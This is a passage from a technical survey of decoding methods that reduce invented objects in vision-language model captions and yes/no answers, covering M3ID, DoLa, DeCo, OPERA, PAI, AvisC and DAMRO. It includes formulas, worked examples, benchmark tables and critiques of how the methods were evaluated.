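At position 10, M3ID still selects "fridge". By position 50, the stronger contrast makes "toaster" score higher than "fridge", but "samovar" scores highest because the image makes it a hundred times more likely than the text alone does. VCD's plausibility constraint would have excluded "samovar". The M3ID formula has no such constraint, since its threshold depends only on the model's confidence in its top word.

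### Captions in the 2024 tests

Favero and colleagues tested M3ID on 5,000 MSCOCO photographs with the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of an early LLaVA model. They compared it with sampling at a temperature of 0.2, which is close to greedy decoding, and with two methods borrowed from text generation, PMI decoding and contrastive decoding. Both methods subtract the prediction without the image at a fixed strength, but PMI decoding does so only when the model is uncertain, while contrastive decoding adds the plausibility constraint. Coverage is the share of labeled objects that the caption mentions.

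| Model and method | Invented objects, CHAIR_i (%) | Captions with an invented object, CHAIR_s (%) | Coverage (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, sampling | 8.1 | 17.5 | 53.3 |
| 7B, PMI | 6.7 | 16.2 | 51.5 |
| 7B, contrastive | 6.3 | 14.8 | 55.2 |
| 7B, M3ID | 5.9 | 13.8 | 55.1 |
| 13B, sampling | 7.4 | 18.5 | 55.2 |
| 13B, PMI | 6.5 | 16.6 | 54.7 |
| 13B, contrastive | 6.5 | 14.5 | 54.7 |
| 13B, M3ID | 5.5 | 13.2 | 54.0 |

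Captions generated with M3ID contained the fewest invented objects at both sizes, with little change in coverage. Contrastive decoding, whose strength doesn't increase as the text grows, achieved most of the same improvement over sampling. The share of captions with an invented object was 1.0 and 1.3 points lower with M3ID than with contrastive decoding, but M3ID's scores had a standard deviation of 0.8.

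Because M3ID strengthens the influence of the image as the text grows, it should help more in longer captions. When Favero and colleagues asked for detailed descriptions, 35.6% of the smaller model's captions contained an invented object with sampling, 33.7% with contrastive decoding and 28.8% with M3ID. M3ID had a clear advantage here, though coverage fell from 71.1% to 67.4%. With the larger model, the figures were 31.8%, 28.7% and 27.5%, so the growing strength added little over contrastive decoding.

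The paper also reports that M3ID removed every invented object from 18% of the larger model's captions and introduced one into only 2.4%. These figures imply a net improvement of almost 16 points, but the main results show an improvement of about 5 points on what should be the same test, so the main results are safer to cite.

Favero and colleagues also used M3ID to create 10,000 training examples. Each example paired an M3ID caption with one that the model had continued without the image after the first sentence. They then trained LLaVA to prefer the M3ID caption, using direct preference optimization (DPO). M3ID with DPO lowered the share of captions with an invented object slightly further, to 13.5% for the smaller model and 12.6% for the larger.

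### Losing the obvious objects

A correction that is too strong makes captions worse. Favero and colleagues varied λ and the threshold for the smaller model:

| λ | Threshold | CHAIR_i (%) | CHAIR_s (%) | Coverage (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling, no correction | – | 8.0 | 17.8 | 53.5 |
| 0.001 | 0.3 | 7.3 | 17.4 | 53.7 |
| 0.02 | 0.3 | 5.8 | 13.6 | 55.0 |
| 0.03 | 0.3 | 6.2 | 14.7 | 52.0 |
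| 0.1 | 0.3 | 7.2 | 16.3 | 45.5 |
| 0.02 | 0.01 | 6.9 | 16.6 | 52.5 |
| 0.02 | 0.5 | 6.1 | 14.9 | 54.6 |

With λ at 0.1, the contrast strength reaches 19 by the 30th token. Most of the benefit disappears, and coverage falls by 8 points because the captions leave out objects that the text makes easy to guess. One caption mentions a dog on a leash but not the man standing with it. The words "a dog on a leash" make "man" likely even without the image, so the subtraction lowers its score. Another caption omits the blue van that dominates the picture.

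With a threshold of 1, the correction applies to almost every word. As the correction grew stronger, the captions first became ungrammatical and then turned into apparently random tokens, some of them Cyrillic.

Two of the settings in the table almost switch the correction off. With λ at 0.001, the strength is only 0.1 at the 100th token. With the threshold at 0.01, the correction would act only when every token had a probability below 1%, which is rare. Yet CHAIR_i was 7.3% and 6.9% with these settings, respectively, compared with 8.0% for sampling. Between a third and a half of the improvement from 8.0% to 5.8% may therefore have another cause, perhaps that M3ID, as published, takes the highest-scoring token while the baseline samples. These settings account for less of the improvement in CHAIR_s.

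### Answers decided by the first word

In a yes/no question, the first word of the response usually determines the answer, and M3ID's contrast strength is only 0.02 at that word. As described so far, the method would change almost no answers on POPE or on closed medical questions, such as whether an X-ray shows a fracture.

Favero and colleagues therefore add an offset for the text between the image and the answer. For POPE they set it to 10 tokens, roughly the length of the question, which gives a strength of about 0.22. The supplement shows the offset with a plus sign in one place and a minus sign in another. Only the plus sign makes sense, because a minus sign would make the strength negative for the first word and so increase the influence of the language prior.

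The effect on a yes/no answer can be worked out exactly. Write m_c for the lead of "yes" over "no" in log probability with the image, and m_u for the same lead without it. M3ID answers "yes" only if

$$m_c > (1-\gamma_t)\, m_u$$

Since m_u depends only on the wording of the question, M3ID changes how confident the model must be before it says "yes". Suppose that without the image the model would give "yes" a probability of 90%:

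| Position, including any offset | Contrast strength | Probability of "yes" needed with the image |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02 | 51% |
| 10 | 0.22 | 60% |
| 50 | 1.7 | 80% |

This suits a model that answers "yes" too often, as the early LLaVA did. It answered "yes" to 84% of POPE questions, though "yes" was correct for only 50%. With M3ID, the smaller model's share of "yes" answers fell to 72.9% and its accuracy rose from 64.9% to 70.3%. The larger model's share fell to 61.8% and its accuracy rose from 63.8% to 77.5%.

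These figures imply that the larger model answered "yes" for 34% of absent objects, down from 70%, while its recognition of present objects fell from about 97% to 89%. Accuracy did improve, but simply requiring more confidence before each "yes" might have achieved much of the gain. A model that already tends to answer "no" wouldn't benefit in the same way.

In the paper's table on what each part of the method contributes, the two POPE results for M3ID are reversed, with 77.5% for the smaller model and 70.3% for the larger. The error is probably in that table, because the main results and a separate test of prompt length both give 70.3% for the smaller model.

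The prompt-length test was meant to show that fading affects even one-word answers. Longer instructions lowered the smaller model's accuracy from 64.9% to 55.6%, and M3ID with an offset of 50 raised it to 65.7%. But the added sentences also explained how to answer and how the model would be evaluated, so distance from the image wasn't the only thing that changed.

If "yes" and "no" share nearly all the probability, one of them always has about 50% or more, so a confidence threshold of 0.3 would always block the correction. The POPE gains therefore suggest either that Favero and colleagues used a higher threshold there or that their model spread its probability over many possible first words.

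With its original settings, M3ID has little effect on later models' short answers. *Lost in Contrast* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested it on five models that named dishes in photographs and answered questions from blind users, using λ = 0.02, a threshold of 0.3, greedy decoding and an offset equal to the length of the instruction. M3ID's answer scores stayed within 1.7 points of ordinary greedy decoding in all ten comparisons, and were lower in five of them. VCD changed the scores by up to 4.4 points, raising some and lowering others.

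### M3ID on newer models

In *CRoPS*, Anand, Jha and colleagues (2026) tested M3ID on detailed captions by more recent models. The share of captions with an invented object fell from 57.0% to 47.1% for the 7B version of LLaVA-1.5 and from 33.2% to 28.8% for Qwen2-VL, though Qwen2-VL's captions also mentioned fewer of the objects that were present. For LLaVA-NeXT, the share fell only from 37.4% to 36.1%, and the proportion of mentioned objects that were invented rose from 8.9% to 9.8%. POPE accuracy rose by 0.7 points for each model. On MathVista, a test of mathematical reasoning about images, Qwen2-VL's score dropped from 56.9 to 52.0.

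The baseline in these tests sampled at a temperature of 1, so less random decoding could improve on it a lot. Beam search with five beams, which involves no contrast, lowered LLaVA-1.5's share from 57.0% to 50.7%, more than half of the reduction M3ID achieved.

Anand and colleagues found the same decline in the image's influence and argue that it undermines M3ID, because the difference between the two predictions becomes less informative as they converge, however strongly M3ID weights it. In one of their examples, M3ID's description of a snowy landscape ends with a cow that isn't in the image. Their own method adds another contrast branch, which lacks both the image and the most important words of the text. That branch's prediction stayed different from the normal one throughout the caption. Using it together with a branch like SID's lowered the share of LLaVA-1.5 captions with an invented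 object to 39.5%.

They also found that M3ID did little to stop models from inventing objects that often appear with a dining table. Like VCD, it favors any word that the image makes more likely, so a table in the image can raise the score of "cup" even when no cup is there. Zheng and colleagues' results suggest that such errors are common. When they gave models five different prompts for the same photograph, about 70% of the invented objects appeared in more than one answer, and these repeated objects often fitted the scene.

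Ren and colleagues object that M3ID bases its contrast strength only on the length of the text, although some words depend on the language prior far more than others. Like M3ID, their method, NoLan, removes the image from the contrast branch, but it sets the strength separately for each token, between 0.8 and 1.6, with higher values when the predictions with and without the image are more alike.

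They report 86.7% accuracy on POPE for the 7B version of LLaVA-1.5, compared with 70.3% for M3ID. But the M3ID figure matches the 2024 result for the older LLaVA, and LLaVA-1.5 with ordinary sampling reaches 81.4% in their own tests. Most of the 16-point gap therefore probably comes from the newer model rather than the better choice of contrast strength.

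## What does DoLa compare, and why might it help a model that also sees?

DoLa, short for decoding by contrasting layers, takes a prediction from partway through a model and subtracts it from the model's final prediction. Both predictions come from the same image and text, whereas VCD damages the image and M3ID removes it. Chuang, Xie and colleagues (2023) designed the method to help text-only language models state facts they had learned in training. Researchers have since applied it to vision-language models, where the errors may have a different cause.

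### Reading a prediction before the last layer

The language model in the 7-billion-parameter version of LLaVA-1.5 has 32 layers. At each position, the model holds a list of numbers called the hidden state, and each layer adds its output to it. After the last layer, the output head converts the hidden state into one logit for each token in the vocabulary.

Because each layer adds to the hidden state rather than replacing it, the output head can also be applied earlier. If h_j is the hidden state after layer j and φ is the output head, the early prediction is

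$$q_j = \text{softmax}(\phi(h_j))$$

*Steering off Course* (Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues, 2025) credits this technique, known as the logit lens, to a 2020 post by the blogger nostalgebraist. A prediction from an earlier layer isn't always meaningful, because training normally fits the output head only to the last layer.

Chuang and colleagues tracked how LLaMA-7B's predictions changed across its 32 layers as it named the first Nigerian to win a Nobel Prize. The predictions for "Wole Soyinka" and "1986" were still changing in the last few layers, while those for words like "was" and words copied from the question hardly changed after the middle layers. They inferred that the later layers contribute factual knowledge, so a word whose probability rises in those layers is more likely to be the correct fact.

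### How DoLa selects a token

For each new token, DoLa works as follows:

1. Run the model once. Keep the final prediction q_N and the early predictions from a set of candidate layers.
2. Measure how much each early prediction differs from the final one, and select the layer M that differs most.
3. Remove every token that fails the plausibility constraint, using the final prediction and a β of 0.1.
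4. Score each remaining token w by how much its log probability rose between the two layers:

$$\text{score}(w) = \log q_N(w) - \log q_M(w)$$

5. Turn the scores into probabilities and pick a token.

The measure in step 2 is the Jensen–Shannon divergence. It compares each of two distributions, p and q, with their average m:

$$\text{JSD}(p,q) = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i p_i \ln\frac{p_i}{m_i} + \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i q_i \ln\frac{q_i}{m_i}, \qquad m_i = \frac{p_i+q_i}{2}$$

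It is 0 for identical distributions and ln 2, about 0.69, for distributions with no token in common.

Suppose the text so far is "The capital of Washington state is", and only three words can come next. Chuang and colleagues use the same question to illustrate the idea, but the numbers here are invented.

| Next word | Layer 16 | Layer 24 | Final layer | Score against layer 16 | Kept? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
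| Seattle | 0.800 | 0.60 | 0.52 | −0.43 | yes |
| Olympia | 0.195 | 0.37 | 0.44 | 0.81 | yes |
| Denver | 0.005 | 0.03 | 0.04 | 2.08 | no |

The divergence from the final layer is 0.047 for layer 16 and 0.003 for layer 24, so DoLa selects layer 16. "Denver" has the highest score because its probability rose eightfold. But the constraint removes it because its probability of 0.04 is below the threshold of 0.1 × 0.52 = 0.052. That leaves "Olympia" with a probability of 78% and "Seattle" with 22%. Greedy decoding without DoLa would have written "Seattle".

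Suppose the question had instead been about the largest city in Washington state, and the model had produced the same numbers. DoLa would then replace the correct answer, "Seattle", with "Olympia". The subtraction favors whatever the later layers add, even when it is wrong. Like ICD, DoLa scores the surviving words only by the difference between two predictions, so a correct answer is at a disadvantage if the earlier layers already favored it.

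### The results of 2023

Chuang and colleagues tested DoLa on four sizes of LLaMA, which Meta released in early 2023. TruthfulQA contains questions that people often answer with a popular misconception. In FACTOR, the model has to pick the accurate continuation of a passage from four options. StrategyQA contains yes-or-no questions that require several steps of reasoning, and GSM8K contains math word problems. The table shows percentages without and with DoLa. For TruthfulQA, this is the share of free-text answers that a version of GPT-3 rated both truthful and informative.

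| Model | TruthfulQA | FACTOR (Wikipedia) | StrategyQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 26.9 → 40.8 | 58.6 → 62.2 | 60.1 → 64.1 | 10.8 → 10.5 |
| LLaMA-13B | 32.4 → 44.6 | 62.6 → 66.2 | 66.6 → 67.6 | 16.7 → 18.0 |
| LLaMA-33B | 31.7 → 49.1 | 69.5 → 70.3 | 69.9 → 72.1 | 33.8 → 35.5 |
| LLaMA-65B | 34.8 → 49.2 | 72.2 → 72.4 | 70.5 → 72.9 | 51.2 → 54.0 |

The TruthfulQA gains are by far the largest, but they combine changes in truthfulness with a drop in non-answers. The prompt allows the model to answer "I have no comment", which counts as truthful but uninformative. With DoLa, LLaMA-33B gave that reply 8% of the time instead of 38%, and its share of truthful answers fell from 62.5% to 56.4%. LLaMA-7B rarely declined to answer even without DoLa, so the rise in its truthful answers from 30.4% to 42.1% is better evidence for the method.

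DoLa also made models repeat earlier sentences, especially in long chains of reasoning. Chuang and colleagues countered this with a repetition penalty of 1.2, which lowers the scores of tokens that have already appeared. The penalty improved DoLa's results on StrategyQA and GSM8K but worsened those of ordinary decoding. It may also explain some of the drop in refusals, because the prompt contains the refusal "I have no comment", and the penalty would discourage that phrase if it counts the prompt's words.

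DoLa's accuracy depends on which layers it can select from. Chuang and colleagues divided each model's layers into two to four groups and used validation questions to decide which group DoLa could select from. The upper layers worked best on TruthfulQA and the lower ones on the other three tests. On FACTOR, selecting layers at random lowered the accuracy of the three larger models. But a single fixed layer, chosen on validation questions, usually did slightly better than DoLa's token-by-token selection.

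DoLa lowered the accuracy of GPT-2 Medium, a small model with 335 million parameters, from 41.0% to 22.2% on the news part of FACTOR. Chuang and colleagues suggest that such a model has too little factual knowledge for its layers to differ usefully.

DoLa adds little decoding time because it needs only one run of the model. In the original tests, it took 1–8% longer per token than ordinary decoding, though later measurements on other hardware and software were higher. In *Attention-Guided Layer Selection for Contrastive Decoding in Large Language Models*, Sakai, Kertkeidkachorn and Shirai (2026) measured 24% for LLaMA-7B, still far below the 83% that Huo and colleagues measured for VCD.

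### Little gain on newer language models

Da Silva and colleagues retested DoLa on ten language models, trying several groups of layers and values of β for each. On the version of TruthfulQA with one correct option, accuracy rose from 26% to 32% for the original LLaMA-7B and from 23% to 26% for Pythia, another early model. Accuracy didn't change for five others, including both tested sizes of Llama 3, and fell by 2 to 5 points for the remaining three. On FACTOR, only the original LLaMA improved by more than a point.

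Da Silva and colleagues also found a flaw in the original multiple-choice scoring. An option's score is the sum of its tokens' scores, which Chuang and colleagues had not converted back into probabilities. These raw scores were all positive, so longer options got higher totals, and the correct option in TruthfulQA is often the longest. Da Silva and colleagues could raise a model's result just by adding a constant to its ordinary logits, without comparing layers. Chuang and colleagues had reported results with and without the conversion in their appendix. The share of probability that LLaMA-7B gave to true answers rose from 40.6% to 52.2% with the conversion and to 63.8% without it, so omitting the conversion accounts for about half of the larger gain.

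Sakai and colleagues found that DoLa raised Mistral-7B's accuracy on TruthfulQA from 30.8% to 35.1%, which seems to contradict the retest. But they followed the original scoring, and both groups found no change for this model on the news part of FACTOR, so the scoring probably explains the disagreement on TruthfulQA. It doesn't explain the 4-point gain Sakai and colleagues also found on the Wikipedia part of FACTOR, which Da Silva and colleagues didn't test.

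One reason for the weak results is that early predictions in newer models contain almost no information. In *PruneCD*, Yu, Lee and colleagues (2025) ran Llama-3.1-8B on 1,000 trivia questions and measured the entropy of its predictions, which is higher the more evenly the probability is spread. Entropy averaged 1.37 for the final layer and 11.75 for the early layer DoLa selected. The maximum is 11.76, when probability is spread evenly over all of Llama 3.1's roughly 128,000 tokens. On average, the two layers' top 25 tokens had fewer than one in common.

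Subtracting a flat prediction changes every score by the same amount, so greedy decoding gives its usual answer, as it does when the second run in VCD is useless. DoLa's selection rule makes choosing a flat prediction more likely, because a flat prediction tends to differ a lot from a confident one. The selected layer also varies less than the rule's description suggests. Sakai and colleagues found that in LLaMA-7B the rule selected layer 16, the earliest candidate, for more than 80% of tokens on TruthfulQA.

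The scores Yu and colleagues report for Llama-3.1-8B mostly fit this pattern. DoLa raised the share of exact answers on TriviaQA only from 67.0% to 67.3%. It had a larger effect on TruthfulQA, where the model again answered more questions and got more of them wrong. Informative answers rose from 42.0% to 66.5%, while truthful answers fell from 88.9% to 79.1%.

Yu and colleagues get the weaker prediction by skipping a few layers and running the rest of the model, instead of stopping early. This prediction had an entropy of 2.27 and shared 15.5 of the top 25 tokens with the full model. Subtracting it raised truthful answers to 92.8% and informative ones to 85.2%.

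### A test on Chinese clinical text

Extracting information from medical text is a poor fit for DoLa, because the model can find most of the answer in the text instead of recalling it. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Hallucinations of Large Language Models in Medical Information Extraction*, tested two fine-tuned models on six Chinese tasks, such as listing a patient's symptoms from a conversation with a doctor. DoLa scored below greedy decoding in nine of the twelve comparisons, and its three gains were all under 0.6 points. In the worst case, ChatGLM-6B's F1 score fell from 71.6 to 38.7. DoLa had mostly selected layer 2 or layer 8, which Xu and colleagues take as a sign that its way of amplifying facts doesn't suit the task. If they also used the published repetition penalty, it would have lowered the scores too, since the correct output repeats labels such as "positive"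 line after line.

### What could carry over to images

A vision-language model contains an ordinary language model, so DoLa runs on it unchanged. It might help when the model recognizes what is in the picture but gives the wrong fact about it, such as identifying a landmark correctly and then naming the wrong city. For this to work, the language model's layers must differ in useful ways, and the retests are discouraging. LLaVA-1.5 is built on Vicuna, a fine-tuned version of Llama 2, and Da Silva and colleagues found almost no gain from DoLa with Llama 2 of the same size.

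DoLa could help a vision-language model if the early layers it subtracts rely on language rather than the image. In *Spotlight and Shadow*, Wu, Jin and colleagues (2026) read answers to POPE questions from every layer of two models. Errors were most common in the early layers, where they peaked at 61% for LLaVA-1.5 and 44% for LLaVA-NeXT. The researchers argue that these layers can't yet relate the image to words and so rely on the language prior. However, guessing on a yes/no test gives about 50% errors, so the figures are just as consistent with early layers that have no usable answer. Subtracting such layers would achieve little.

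The evidence against a visual benefit is more specific. In *MLLM can see?*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2024) examined LLaVA-1.5's early predictions just before each object it had invented in captions of 500 photographs. When a correct word was also among the likely candidates, it was usually ahead of the invented one somewhere between layers 20 and 28, then lost its lead in the last few layers. In 91% of cases, the invented word was also a likely candidate when the model had no image, which points to the language prior as the cause.

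DoLa is based on the opposite assumption. Suppose a picture shows an umbrella and no bird. Layer 24 gives "umbrella" a probability of 0.5 and "bird" 0.1, while the final layer gives them 0.3 and 0.4. If DoLa selects layer 24 for the comparison, it multiplies the final odds of "bird" over "umbrella" by five, because the probability of "bird" rose after that layer while that of "umbrella" fell. Selecting a lower layer would probably do less damage, but mainly because its prediction contains so little information.

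DoLa can still change answers to yes/no questions about an image without improving perception. Let m_N be the lead of "yes" over "no" in log probability at the final layer, and m_M the same lead at the early one. After the subtraction, the lead is

$$m_{\text{DoLa}} = m_N - m_M$$

If both words pass the constraint and the final layer gives "yes" a probability of 60%, the result depends on the early layer as follows:

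| "Yes" at the early layer | "Yes" after DoLa |
|---|---|
| 30% | 78% |
| 50% | 60% |
| 55% | 55% |
| 70% | 39% |

DoLa makes the model more confident in its answer when the early layer favored the other answer, and less confident when the early layer favored the same one. If the early layer favors "yes" regardless of the question, DoLa only raises the confidence needed to answer "yes", as M3ID does.

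*Mitigating Hallucination in Multimodal LLMs with Layer Contrastive Decoding* (2025) proposes a variant that does weaken the image. Layer Contrastive Decoding compares layers of the image encoder instead of the language model. It produces one prediction from the features in the encoder's last layer and another from those in its first layer, then subtracts the second prediction from the first. Despite the similar name, it works more like VCD than like DoLa.

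### DoLa on everyday photographs

Wu and colleagues, Wang and colleagues, and a third group compared DoLa with ordinary decoding on photographs. The third group's paper, *When Instruction-Visual Binding Weakens* (2026), reports results for two models. The table shows scores without DoLa, then with it.

| Model | Source | Captions with an invented object (%) | POPE F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| InstructBLIP | Wang and colleagues | 58.8 → 48.4 | 80.0 → 83.4 |
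| InstructBLIP | *When Instruction-Visual Binding Weakens* | 54.2 → 66.2 | – |
| LLaVA-1.5 | Wang and colleagues | 45.0 → 47.8 | 82.2 → 83.2 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | Wu and colleagues | 49.6 → 47.1 | 82.2 → 84.6 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | *When Instruction-Visual Binding Weakens* | 51.0 → 47.6 | – |
| MiniGPT-4 | Wang and colleagues | 31.8 → 32.2 | 58.5 → 72.8 |
| Qwen-VL | Wang and colleagues | 46.0 → 46.8 | 85.2 → 85.8 |
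| LLaVA-NeXT | Wu and colleagues | 32.8 → 31.3 | 82.2 → 84.8 |

The caption results show no consistent benefit. DoLa lowered InstructBLIP's rate of invented objects by 10 points in one test and raised it by 12 in another, so the outcome probably depends on settings such as the prompt, the baseline or the group of layers. Most of the other changes are too small to interpret. With the 500 photographs Wang and colleagues used, a rate near 50% has a standard error of about 2 points. In Wu and colleagues' tests, beam search lowered LLaVA-1.5's rate to 46.3%, slightly below the rate with DoLa.

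POPE scores rose every time, which is consistent with a change in how readily the models answer "yes". MiniGPT-4 gained the most, but its gain is the least convincing evidence of better perception because its F1 started at 58.5, and answering "yes" to every question would have raised it to 66.7.

On the newer Qwen2.5-VL, DoLa did about as well as the methods that alter the input. *Residual Decoding* reports invented objects in 28.2% of captions with DoLa, 27.9% with VCD and 30.9% with ICD.

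### Adding an earlier layer instead of subtracting it

If the correct object is most prominent before the last layers, a decoding method should restore that earlier prediction. Wang and colleagues' method, DeCo, does this. Among the likely candidates for the next token, it finds the one with the highest probability anywhere in layers 20 to 28, and takes the layer where that peak occurs. It then adds that layer's logits to the final ones:

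$$z_{\text{DeCo}}(w) = z_{\text{final}}(w) + \alpha\, p_{\max}\, z_{\text{earlier}}(w)$$

Here p_max is the earlier layer's highest probability, so the layer has less influence when that probability is low. In the umbrella example, with α at 0.6 and p_max at 0.5, the weight on layer 24 is 0.3, which is just enough to put "umbrella" ahead of "bird".

With greedy decoding, DeCo lowered the share of LLaVA-1.5's captions with an invented object from 45.0% to 37.8%, and it beat DoLa on all four models in both tests. Randomly moving the selected layer up or down by as many as five layers made the captions worse, so the gain depends on which layer DeCo adds. When α was too high, the captions began to repeat words. The selection rule is also unreliable, since the word that peaked in the earlier layers was correct in only 62% of the cases Wang and colleagues examined.

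*Mitigating Hallucinations via Inter-Layer Consistency Aggregation in Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) follows the same reasoning but combines the hidden states of many previous layers instead of relying on one. Wu and colleagues' method, DAID, both adds and subtracts. It adds the layer that gives the image tokens the most attention and subtracts an earlier layer that gives them the least. With the published settings, the combined score is

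$$z_{\text{DAID}} = 1.2\, z_{\text{final}} + 0.96\, z_{\text{most}} - 0.2\, z_{\text{least}}$$

DAID gives the added layer almost five times the weight of the subtracted one, so it resembles DeCo more than DoLa. It reduced the share of captions with an invented object from 49.6% to 35.9% for LLaVA-1.5 and from 32.8% to 24.2% for LLaVA-NeXT. DoLa reduced these shares to 47.1% and 31.3%.

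## Which methods change where the model looks instead?

Like SID, five other decoding methods use the attention weights that a model gives to earlier tokens. PAI and ASCD change these weights. OPERA, AvisC and DAMRO only measure them and use the result to adjust the scores for the next token.

### Scores and weights

An attention head compares a list of numbers for the current position, the query q, with a list for every token so far, the key k. The comparison gives each token j a raw score:

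$$s_j = \frac{q \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d}}$$

Here d is the length of the lists. Softmax turns the scores into weights, just as it turns logits into probabilities. Each token also has a third list, its value, and the head's output is the sum of the values, each multiplied by its weight. Since the weights add up to one, more attention to the image means less to the text. A high weight doesn't prove that a token decided the answer, because its value may contain little useful information.

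### OPERA: when later words lean on a full stop

In long captions, many consecutive tokens often attend strongly to the same earlier token, typically one with little meaning, such as a full stop. *OPERA* (Huang, Dong and colleagues, 2023) suggests that these "summary tokens" collect information from the text so far. Later words then depend more on the summary than on the image, so the model may write "cars" only because the text mentioned a road.

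Hallucinations often began within ten tokens of this pattern. In captions of 5,000 photographs, invented objects were also more common after more summary tokens had appeared. But longer texts contain more summary tokens, and invented objects become more common later in a caption anyway, so the correlation doesn't show that the pattern causes them.

OPERA adds two rules to beam search with five beams. The first is a penalty on candidates that continue the pattern. For each recently written token j, OPERA multiplies together the weights that it receives from its own position and every later one, then takes the largest product:

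$$\phi = \max_j \prod_{i=j}^{t} \sigma\, a_{ij}$$

Here a_ij is the weight that position i gives to token j, t is the position of the candidate, and σ is a scale factor of 50. The calculation excludes image and prompt tokens. Suppose a full stop gets weights of 0.04, 0.05 and 0.04 from three positions. The scaled weights are 2, 2.5 and 2, and their product is 10. For a word with weights of 0.01, 0.03 and 0.01, the product is 0.375. OPERA subtracts the largest product from the candidate's logit, and a penalty of 10 would rule out almost any candidate.

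The second rule, a rollback, handles cases where the pattern becomes visible only after every beam contains the error. OPERA records which token had the largest product at each recent step. If the same token is recorded at least 15 times, the decoder returns to it and chooses a different next word.

The original tests used detailed captions of 500 MSCOCO photographs. The table shows the percentage that contained an invented object:

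| Model | Greedy | Beam search | OPERA |
|---|---|---|---|
| InstructBLIP | 58.8 | 55.6 | 46.4 |
| MiniGPT-4 | 31.8 | 30.6 | 26.2 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 45.0 | 48.8 | 44.6 |
| Shikra | 55.8 | 50.4 | 36.2 |

The improvement is large for Shikra, another open model from 2023. On LLaVA-1.5, however, OPERA barely beat greedy decoding, and changing σ from 50 to 45 or 55 raised the rate to 47.8% or 47.5%, close to that of beam search. With captions limited to 64 tokens, OPERA lowered LLaVA-1.5's rate from 18.8% to 14.2%. That is a larger proportional drop than in long captions, where summary tokens should do more harm.

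LLaVA-1.5's F1 on POPE was 85.4 with OPERA and 84.9 with beam search. Huang and colleagues call the POPE gains marginal and explain that the answers are too short for the pattern to develop. By the same reasoning, OPERA should act much like ordinary beam search on short answers to medical questions.

### PAI: raising attention to the image

PAI ("pay attention to image") is a response to what its developers call text inertia. In *Paying More Attention to Image*, Liu, Zheng and Chen (2024) took captions with an invented object, removed the image, and had the models continue from only the instruction and the text before the error. The models often produced the same object again, as would be expected from a strong language prior.

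PAI raises the raw score that the current position gives to each image token:

$$s'_j = s_j + \alpha\,|s_j|$$

Relative to the text tokens, this multiplies the image token's weight by $e^{\alpha|s_j|}$. With α at 0.5, the setting for LLaVA-1.5, the effect is as follows:

| Raw score | New score | Weight relative to text |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | × 2.7 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | × 1.3 |
| −2 | −1 | × 2.7 |

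Liu and colleagues wanted the boost to follow the model's original attention, so that low values would change little. This works for positive scores, but a token with a strongly negative score, which originally received almost no attention, gets the same boost as one with a strongly positive score.

PAI doesn't change attention in the early layers, because they are still encoding the content of the input. It starts at the layers where the hidden states have stabilized and heads tend to put spare attention on the first token of the sequence. For Shikra, changing every layer removed the whole benefit.

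The second step subtracts a prediction made without the image:

$$z_{\text{PAI}}(w) = \gamma\, z_{\text{image}}(w) - (\gamma-1)\, z_{\text{text}}(w)$$

With γ at 1.1, this is VCD's formula with a contrast strength of only 0.1 and, as in M3ID, no image in the contrast branch. Most of PAI's improvement on LLaVA-1.5 comes from the attention boost. When α was only 0.1, 47.4% of the model's captions contained an invented object, compared with 46.2% without PAI.

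In the main test, PAI cut LLaVA-1.5's caption hallucination rate from 46.6% to 24.8% with greedy decoding, a far larger drop than OPERA's. POPE accuracy rose by about one point, from 84.8% to 85.8%. A separate test of the settings shows that the caption result depends heavily on α. The last column gives coverage estimated from the published F1 and CHAIR scores.

| α | Captions with an invented object (%) | F1 for objects mentioned | Labeled objects mentioned (%) |
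|---|---|---|---|
| No PAI | 46.2 | 75.9 | 68 |
| 0.2 | 47.4 | 76.9 | 69 |
| 0.4 | 42.4 | 76.9 | 69 |
| 0.5 | 24.6 | 74.7 | 62 |
| 0.6 | 7.8 | 62.6 | 47 |

Nearly all of the benefit appears between 0.4 and 0.6, and coverage drops over the same range. At 0.7, the output was too poor to score.

The captions also become repetitive. Zheng and colleagues found that PAI made models repeat details, such as boats docked at a harbor, in sentence after sentence. One of the examples Liu and colleagues chose to illustrate PAI's success has the same flaw. It states twice that a bench is in the middle of the scene with trees and bushes behind it. When a model repeats details instead of naming new objects, it has fewer chances to invent one.

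*PAINT* (2025) argues that PAI can amplify noise because it boosts all image tokens regardless of their importance. An even more uniform boost does seem harmful. When Liu and colleagues added 1 to the attention score of every image token, which multiplies each token's weight by 2.7 relative to the text, the share of captions with an invented object rose from 46.2% to 52.8%. More attention to the image is therefore not enough by itself, and PAI may work partly by redistributing attention among the image tokens. *Modality Bias in LVLMs* (2025) adds that some hallucinations occur when a model attends too much to the image and too little to the text, and PAI could make those worse.

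### AvisC and DAMRO: image tokens that attract too much attention

AvisC and DAMRO address a different problem, in which a few image tokens receive most of the model's attention. Both build a contrast branch from those tokens and subtract its prediction.

Woo, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Don't Miss the Forest for the Trees*, found that LLaVA-1.5 and InstructBLIP concentrate their attention on a few image tokens even when every part of the image is identical. The researchers call these blind tokens. Setting them to zero hardly changed the models' answers, while setting all the others to zero often left "yes" and "no" about equally likely. However, zeroing the others removes most of the image, which would disrupt the answers whatever the blind tokens contained.

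For each new token, AvisC works as follows:

1. Select the layers that attend most to the image, until together they account for half of all attention to it.
2. Average the weight that each image token receives in those layers. Any token more than one standard deviation above the mean counts as blind.
3. Run the model again with every other image token set to zero.
4. Subtract the second prediction using VCD's formula and constraint, with α at 2.5 for LLaVA-1.5 and 3 for InstructBLIP.

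DAMRO instead selects its tokens using attention in the image encoder. The encoder divides the image into patches and adds a class token, which gathers information about the whole image. Gong, Ming and colleagues (2024) observed in *DAMRO* that the class token attends mostly to a few patches, often in the background, and that the language model tends to favor the same positions. DAMRO's contrast branch contains only the patches that receive the most attention from the class token, ten for LLaVA-1.5 and four for InstructBLIP. This selection stays fixed for the whole answer, whereas AvisC's can change with every token.

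Attention to the top three image positions is only weakly linked to hallucination. These positions received 6.1% of the language model's attention to the image when it named an invented object, and 5.5% when it named a real one.

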